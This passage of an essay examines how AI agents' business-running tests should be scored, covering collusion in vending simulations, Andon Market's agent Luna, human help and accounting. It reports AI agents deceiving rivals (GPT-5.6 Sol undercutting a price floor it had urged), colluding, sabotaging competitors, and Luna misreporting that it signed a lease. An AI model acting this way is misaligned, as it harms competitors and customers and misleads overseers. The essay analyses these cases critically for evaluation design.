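Sellers can avoid some of the losses from competition by agreeing to keep prices high. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals in July to accept the $2.15 price floor by promising that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days, and then undercut them by a cent.

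A seller can gain by slightly undercutting its rivals. At $2.15 it makes 65 cents on a drink that costs it $1.50. If a price one cent lower attracts all the customers of three identical machines, the seller makes 64 cents on three times as many drinks, almost tripling its profit. Each rival then has the same reason to undercut the new price. When buyers choose the cheapest of several identical products, even two sellers can drive the price down almost to cost, so profits can fall faster than in Cournot's example.

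Opus 5 also proposed that each machine sell different products, according to TechFeed. This would remove the reason to undercut each other's prices, but competitors who agree to divide a market this way are normally breaking the law, just as they are when they fix prices. Sellers may lawfully choose different products on their own.

It isn't clear that the July agreements helped the agents much. Opus 5 colluded in every game, but its balance fell by more than any other model's. Andon Labs reports that in September, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. None of the three models colluded that month, and their balances were 12% to 27% lower than in solo play. The models and opponents were different from July's, so this doesn't show that honest competition earns more. Cartels can succeed in the simulation. Claude Opus 4.6's earlier one raised the price of water, as Futurism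 also reported.

Agents may not need to communicate to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of AI agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. The agents could see past prices and sales and keep notes, but they couldn't message each other. They were told to maximise long-run profit, and the instructions didn't mention colluding. They settled on prices above the competitive level, sometimes close to what a single seller would charge. Small changes in the instructions affected how high prices went, and judging by their notes, the agents seemed to be avoiding price wars.

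This complicates a money-earning test because an agent can raise its profit by being slow to cut prices, without improving its product or lowering its costs. An audit of its emails would find no agreement with other sellers, and without an agreement, similar prices aren't illegal in themselves in the United States.

Even perfect collusion would not let agents in a crowded market pass a tenfold test. If five lamp sellers acted as one, each would sell 6,000 lamps at $40 and make $180,000, which is more than the $100,000 they each make by competing but far less than the $900,000 needed. The arrangement would also be unstable, because a seller could make $324,000 by secretly raising its sales to 18,000 lamps while the others kept to 6,000.

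Buyers may use agents too, which could weaken the pressure to offer good value. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses and negotiate with the businesses' agents. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made response speed 10 to 30 times more advantageous than quality. A seller's profit there might mainly reflect how quickly its agent replies. People could reduce this bias by having their agents collect several offers before choosing.

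### New products and fast copies

In Suleyman's 2023 test, the agent has to design a product. His defenders can argue that this makes retail unlike futures trading, where one trader's gain is another's loss. A seller with a useful new product can make money while its customers also benefit, so if 20 agents invent 20 things that people want, they could all make a profit.

The argument is sound, and the lamp market shows that agents can be useful even when their profits are falling. With one seller, buyers pay $40 for lamps they value at $40 to $70, and in total the lamps are worth $450,000 more to them than they pay. With five sellers, the price is $20 and this benefit rises to $1.25 million. A test that counts only profit would show a decline, because the sellers' combined profit falls by $400,000, but buyers gain $800,000.

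A new product earns its inventor more the longer it stays unique. Suppose the lone lamp seller would make $150,000 a month for six months. If one copycat arrives after two months and they then compete as in Cournot's example, the inventor makes a total profit of about $567,000. If four arrive after one month, it makes about $233,000. Agents that can read a product page, contact a factory and open a shop within days would shorten the inventor's lead. A print-on-demand T-shirt is especially easy to copy, since the imitator needs no factory. A patent, a trusted brand or an exclusive supplier would lengthen the lead, but these are hard to get within a few months.

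Shops with different products also compete for attention. Suppose an agent makes $30 on a sale before advertising, and one in 50 people who click on its advertisement buys something. Each click is then worth 60 cents to the agent. If ten agents with similar margins bid for the same advertising space, the winner may have to pay close to 60 cents per click. The advertising platform would then collect most of the profit, even though all ten products were new.

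### A dollar target or a human rival

A fixed dollar target therefore gets harder to reach as capable agents spread. The first agent to attempt Suleyman's test may face human competitors who take weeks to respond, while one that attempts it two years later could face thousands of agents at least as good as itself. If the later agent fails, it isn't necessarily less capable than the first.

A fairer measure of capability would compare the agent with human-run businesses in the same market over the same months. Suppose four human lamp sellers pay $10 a lamp, while an AI agent bargains its factory down to $4. The same equations give a price of $19. The agent sells 15,000 lamps and makes a profit of $225,000, while each human seller makes $81,000.

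| Agent's situation | Final balance | Tenfold test | Compared with human sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, pays $10 a lamp | $1,000,000 | Pass | Nobody to compare with |
| Four human rivals, everyone pays $10 | $200,000 | Fail | Equal |
| Four human rivals, agent pays $4 | $325,000 | Fail | 2.8 times their profit |

The agent in the last row fails the test even though it is the best bargainer, while the agent in the first row passes because it has no competition.

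A relative score also adjusts for a boom or a recession, which would affect everyone in the market. But it has to include the human businesses that closed during the test, or the agent's rivals would look better than they were. The comparison also has to use the same market. *Vending-Bench* (2026), a technical guide to the benchmark, lists a human baseline of $844 over 67 days, but that is for the original version, so it can't show how a person would have done in the 2026 games.

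Scoring agents relative to their rivals can encourage sabotage. An agent that gives up $10,000 to make each rival lose $50,000 ends up poorer but ranks higher. Opus 4.6 did something similar when it sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Testers could discourage this by reporting each agent's own profit alongside its ranking and checking how it treated its rivals.

A ranking against other agents doesn't show progress. GPT-6 Sol made 50% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a machine alone. If every seller on a street upgraded from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, their rankings might not change, and much of the improvement could reach customers as lower prices. A comparison with human sellers would show the improvement while enough of them remained in the market.

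Profit in dollars is still the right measure for anyone watching for self-sustaining AI, because an agent has to pay for its computers however well it does against its rivals. At the March 2026 contract price, renting eight data-centre chips for six months cost about $82,000. The lamp market could support five agents that each needed that much hardware. A sixth would reduce each agent's profit to about $73,000, too little to pay the rent.

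## What should count as unsupervised operation

Testers assume that the agent earned the money, whether they compare it with a dollar target or with human sellers. If its owner chose the products or paid the rent, the owner is responsible for part of the result. People who propose money-earning tests therefore want the agent to work with little or no supervision, but they disagree about how much human help to allow.

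### No help, or only some kinds

On a strict view, an agent is unsupervised only if nobody helps it at all. Andon Labs, which runs the AI-managed shop and café, aims for this. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of the company's investor Y Combinator, describes "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The strict rule is simple and leaves little to dispute when someone claims a pass. It also suits people worried about self-sustaining AI, because an AI that had left its developer might have nobody to sign documents for it.

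But current agents can't open a shop on those terms. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market in San Francisco, claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary. PYMNTS also reports that Anthropic's office vending agents still needed substantial human support after engineers gave them better tools. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, though published classifications already include them. A strict test would fail every agent the first time it needed a lease, mostly because of the law.

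Suleyman's permissive 2023 version let a person open the bank account, sign, and approve "various points", as long as "the work would all be done by an AI". Approving gives the person more control than signing does, because someone who can veto every order a business places is partly running it. Suleyman didn't say how many points the person could approve or what should happen if the person refused.

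Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson takes a position in between. According to Lichtenberg, he says his businesses have no human "decision-makers", though people do the physical work. That is closer to a usable rule, but it depends on what counts as making a decision.

### Hands, judgement and money

A helper can carry out an agent's instructions, supply judgement or absorb its losses, and one person may do all three. Suppose an agent asks its owner to sign a factory contract for 5,000 desk lamps. The owner notices that the contract specifies the wrong plug, tells the agent to correct it, signs, and pays the factory's $4,000 fee for the change herself. She carries out an instruction when she signs, supplies judgement when she notices the plug, and absorbs a loss when she pays the fee.

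A human helper who carries out the agent's instructions does little damage to the test, since the agent can't lift boxes itself, just as it can't hold a bank account in its own name. The result is much harder to interpret if the helper supplies judgement, because that is what the test is supposed to measure. A helper who absorbs the agent's losses raises the final balance directly.

Testers can check whether a helper only carried out instructions by asking whether a stranger in the helper's place would have produced the same result. The stranger has the ordinary skills of the job and does anything lawful the agent asks, but never volunteers an opinion. This stranger would have signed for 5,000 lamps with the wrong plug, so an owner who caught the mistake did more than carry out instructions.

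The same check applies to the baristas in Andon Labs' Stockholm café, who talked the agent Mona out of cooking eggs in a high-speed oven. The stranger would have cooked the eggs that way, and would have made sandwiches from the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that, as Willison notes, Mona ordered because fresh ones kept spoiling.

Some help could count as supervision or not, depending on what the helpers did. Andon Labs helped Luna with harder tasks such as permits, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The staff supplied judgement if they worked out which permits the shop needed, but a stranger could have done the same work if they only submitted forms that Luna had filled in.

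The check also separates requests from questions. The stranger can obey "Please sign at $8 a lamp" but can't answer "Is $8 a good price?", so the agent would have to decide for itself. An owner who approved every order passes the check, even if she was free to refuse, but she fails it if she refused any order.

Testers can sometimes run a version of this check by returning the agent to the moment before a person gave it a hint, leaving out the hint, and seeing what it does. Andon Labs did something similar with a staff dismissal at the shop, replaying the situation with seven AI models, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). A replay shows the agent's next decision, but not how months of trading would have gone after that.

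Using a stranger with no opinions does not reveal absorbed losses, because the stranger can still pay the bills. Finding those losses requires checking the accounts.

### Luna and the Board

Thirteen days into the experiment, Luna replied to sceptics on the forum Hacker News in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*. Someone had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's, but Luna gave examples instead. It said it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell local art on consignment and changed the staff schedule, all without prior human approval. When it ran into broken tools, missing capabilities or "strategic uncertainties", it asked "the Board", a group of Andon Labs staff.

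Fixing a broken checkout can fairly count as maintenance because it needs no knowledge of the shop's plans. Adding a capability is harder to classify. If an engineer builds a new stock-tracking tool in the third month because the agent keeps buying too many candles, the engineer has diagnosed a business problem for it. Resolving strategic uncertainty plainly requires judgement, but the post doesn't give the questions or the Board's answers, so readers can't tell how much of the strategy was Luna's.

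Owning the outcomes, another standard Luna suggested, wouldn't prove independence, because a human owner can bear every loss while a hired manager makes every decision. Luna also doesn't own the outcomes legally or financially, though it claimed to. Andon Market is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns outright, according to News Anyway. If the shop fails, Andon Labs loses the money.

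The dismissal of the shop worker who was often late is easier to judge because Andon Labs published the conversations. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy, which called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a staff member reminded Luna of the policy and later told it that the worker had already received warnings. Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting.

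The Star quotes Andon Labs as admitting that "we had to remind her to act". Petersson nevertheless said the company did not need to intervene, because the dismissal was warranted. He evidently meant that nobody had to overrule Luna. But the staff member's prompts changed Luna's decision, so they were interventions. The worker would probably have kept the job if the obedient stranger had been in the staff member's place.

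The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* goes further and claims that every important decision has followed a human prompt. This is too harsh, since the same article credits Luna with choosing the stock, setting the prices and hiring the staff. Luna seems able to make many decisions alone, but less able to notice when one is overdue. In July, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded it as "no issue".

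### Logging what people do

A usable test needs a log of every human act during the run, including the small ones. Each entry should go into one of four categories:

| Category | What the person does | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Restores a tool that the agent was supposed to have | Fixing a broken checkout | None, unless the agent caused the fault |
| Signature | Does what the agent legally or physically can't do, exactly as instructed | Signing a lease | None |
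| Advice | Gives information or an opinion that could change a decision | Reminding Luna of its attendance policy | The run no longer counts as unsupervised |
| Rescue | Prevents, reverses or pays for a mistake | Covering an overdraft | The run no longer counts as unsupervised, and testers deduct the money |

The categories apply to acts rather than people, because the same person may sign a contract and later give advice. Each entry should record the exact words, the time spent and who started the conversation. The last detail matters because an agent that notices a problem and asks for help has managed part of the job. Luna didn't do this with the late worker.

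The number of entries doesn't show how much the help mattered, because one suggestion to sell folding lamps might matter more than fifty reminders to answer emails. Testers could report the balance just before the first advice or rescue as well as the final balance. If an agent that started with $100,000 had $180,000 when its founder suggested the product that took it to $1 million, its unsupervised multiple was 1.8. Advice can also come in the opening instructions, so testers should publish those too.

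The log should also record any change of model. Luna opened the shop on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was running on Claude Fable 5 by July, according to News Anyway. Switching makes sense for a company studying new models, but a year's profit would then be weak evidence of what either model could do by itself.

An agent should still count as unsupervised if people monitor it without stepping in. At Andon Market, software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff, who can intervene over Slack. The monitoring doesn't affect the result unless they do. Giving an agent $100,000 and not checking the account for six months would be reckless. Y Combinator's profile calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", but Andon Labs still had people review the dismissal before it took effect. If a tester has to shut an agent down, the run should end there, and the result should be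 the balance left after the agent's debts.

### Who owns the business and pays if it fails

Before the run starts, testers should state who owns the business, who employs its staff and who is liable if someone sues. Andon Labs owns Andon Market and employs its staff. The Next Web points out that liability is much harder to determine when no person or company is responsible for the agent.

An owner can add or withdraw money, so the rules should forbid both, or at least require testers to record each transfer and remove it from the result. Guarantees are harder to see. A landlord who wouldn't rent to an unknown business may accept one whose parent company promises to cover the rent. If a commercial guarantor would charge 5% of a year's rent for that promise, it is worth $4,500 on a lease of $7,500 a month, even if the landlord never makes a claim.

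Staff should get their wages even if the agent runs out of cash, as Andon Labs has promised. But any wages the business can't pay are still its debt, so its final net worth can be below zero. If the score stops at zero, an agent has more reason to gamble, because someone else pays for any losses beyond that point.

A human proxy must also be free to refuse an illegal instruction, since the proxy may face legal action for carrying it out. The log should record each refusal as a rescue.

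### What the agent starts with

In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 turned $500 into an average of $11,182, about 22 times its seed capital. Small sums are easier to multiply because a tiny business has more room to grow. The same $10,682 profit on $100,000 would be a multiple of only 1.11. A tenfold test that lets the owner choose the starting sum is therefore close to meaningless, and testers should report the dollar profit as well as the multiple.

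The $500 also leaves out the vending machine. Suppose the machine cost $4,000 and would sell for $3,000 after a year:

return multiple = ($11,182 + $3,000) ÷ ($500 + $4,000) ≈ 3.2

A machine, a brand or a customer list outlasts the run, so testers should include its starting value in the seed capital and its closing value in the final net worth. Rent, computing and labour are used up during the run, so testers should deduct them as costs. If an AI company lets its agent use a model for free, that use should be deducted at the price an outside customer would pay.

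Publicity is harder to value, but it can matter a great deal to a shop. One rough way to value it is to estimate what it would have cost to attract the same visitors through advertising. If news stories bring in 1,000 people and advertising costs $3 per visitor, the stories are worth about $3,000. Barmann admitted that his reporting on Andon Market served the company's interests. Luna acknowledged in its post that curiosity brings in some customers, but said this couldn't sustain a three-year lease.

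### A 40% gain that was a 70% loss

These rules can change a result completely. Suppose an AI-run shop starts with $100,000 and reports $140,000 in cash after a year, with no stock or debts. Its backers didn't charge it for rent, for the 120 hours the founders spent on it, or for computing:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reported final balance | $140,000 |
| Free rent, 12 months at $7,500 | −$90,000 |
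| Founders' time, 120 hours at $100 | −$12,000 |
| Computing | −$8,000 |
| Adjusted final balance | $30,000 |

The multiple falls from 1.4 to 0.3. A shop that seemed to have gained 40% lost 70% of its seed capital.

The founders' 120 hours should include only work that the business needed. Another 200 hours spent writing blog posts about the experiment would be research or marketing for their own company. If the shop already paid the rent from its sales, deducting it again would count it twice.

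Someone could instead treat the $110,000 of free help as extra seed capital that the agent spent. The multiple is then $140,000 ÷ $210,000, or about 0.67. The loss is $70,000 either way, but 0.67 sounds much better than 0.3, so testers need to choose a method before they see the result. The deduction is better for a test with a stated sum, because it shows what the agent would have ended with if it had received only the $100,000.

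The adjusted figure could still be unfair to the agent. If nobody charged it for rent, it had no reason to look for a cheaper shop or to sell online. A better test would charge the agent for expenses as they arise, as Andon Labs did when it charged Anthropic's first vending agent by the hour for restocking. If every hour of the founders' time costs $100, the agent also has to decide whether asking them a question is worth the money.

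The final balance also needs the usual deductions a business makes when it closes its books. If the shop's $140,000 had included candles priced at $15,000, and a buyer would pay only $4,000 for the lot, the adjusted balance would fall by another $11,000, to $19,000. Unpaid supplier bills, refunds owed and unredeemed gift cards should be subtracted as debts.

A US company that turned $100,000 into $1 million would owe 21% federal tax on its $900,000 profit, or $189,000, which leaves $811,000. To have $1 million after that tax, it would need a profit of about $1.14 million. Suleyman hasn't said whether his target is before or after tax, so anyone running the test has to decide.

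Testers should also set the deadline and the number of runs in advance, so that nobody can end a run at a lucky moment or report only the best one.

### How other fields grade autonomy

Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which depend on the role left to the user. In a lamp business, the levels might look like this:

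| Level | User's role | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the business and asks the agent to draft emails |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Lets the agent lead, but tells it which lamp she prefers |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and approves important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down |

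Suleyman's 2023 version fits level 4. Luna seems to fall between levels 3 and 4, because it takes some strategic questions to the Board. Level 4 still covers both supplying a password, which involves no business judgement, and approving a $40,000 order, which may involve a lot. A level is a useful summary of a log but a poor substitute for it, because it leaves out such differences.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every action. They propose an *assisted evaluation* to find the least help an agent needs to reach a set standard. The agent first attempts the task alone. If it fails, the user helps more in each round, first by approving or rejecting its actions, then by giving feedback, and so on until the agent succeeds.

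This method would suit a money-earning test, but five rounds with $100,000 each would tie up as much as $500,000 and, at six months a round, take two and a half years. Feng and colleagues suggest saving money by starting at the level where the tester expects the agent to succeed. Luck is a bigger problem. An agent that fails alone and passes with an approver may have chosen a more popular product to sell the second time, so each level would need several runs.

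The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters less to someone watching for dangerous AI, because plenty of people would give the approval that level 4 requires. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn revenue after a simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

Car makers use a scale that focuses on who takes over when something goes wrong. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A level 3 system drives but relies on a person to respond when it signals for help, while a level 4 system can handle the situation even if nobody responds, according to the definitions in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. This boundary has confused even engineers, and the trade magazine Assembly reports that the 2021 edition clarified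 it.

Testers could borrow the idea by having the Board ignore every request for advice for a month, while still signing documents and repairing tools. An agent that kept trading sensibly would resemble a level 4 car, while one that stopped ordering stock until it got an answer would be closer to level 3. The shop also needs a plan for when the agent fails. According to The Next Web, two visitors tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June while Luna was offline, and the employee had no authority to take payment.

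The comparison with cars is limited because the driving levels don't grade strategic choices. SAE International (2016) defines the driving task to exclude these choices, such as whether, when and where to travel, so even a fully automated car can leave them to its passenger. An agent in Suleyman's test is given a target of $1 million, but it has to make its own strategic choices, including the product, the market and when to give up on a bad idea.

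### Human founders have help too

Defenders of AI-run businesses can object that these rules hold agents to a stricter standard than people. Human founders have lawyers, accountants, staff and investors, and they still get credit for building a company when a lawyer corrects a contract. A sensible barista would also stop a human owner from cooking eggs in a way that made them explode.

The objection is right about help that the business pays for. Hiring staff was part of Luna's job, and blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs as saying Luna advertised for them because it knew it needed them. If an agent finds a lawyer, pays $3,000 from its own budget and follows the advice, the fee is an ordinary cost and the advice shouldn't count as an intervention. The same goes for a barista whose wages come out of the café's sales. Free advice volunteered by the agent's developer is different, because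 the developer knows the agent's weaknesses and may badly want it to pass.

Tests should still limit paid help. An agent could spend $60,000 on an experienced manager and let that person run everything. This might be an excellent business decision, but the profit would be poor evidence that an AI can plan a product or negotiate with a factory. Testers should therefore publish which decisions the agent delegated, even if it paid full price.

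The accounts also have to reflect any share of the business that investors own. Suppose an agent builds a business worth $1 million, but an investor later put in $300,000 and owns 30% of it. The original owner's share is worth $700,000, seven times the $100,000 seed capital.

The fairest way to handle the remaining help is to give a human manager the same help. The human would get the same $100,000, premises, staff and guarantees, and could consult the same Board at the same hourly price. Ideally, the Board wouldn't know whether a question came from the human or the agent, so it couldn't favour either. Suppose the Board charged $100 an hour. If the agent made $20,000 with 50 hours of the Board's time and the human made $18,000 with five, the human would be ahead by $2,500 after the Board's fees.

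This comparison would show whether a business should hire the agent or the person, but not whether the agent could manage without a Board, which matters more for self-sustaining AI. The human's result is irrelevant to that question. To answer it, testers would have to see what happens when the Board stops answering.
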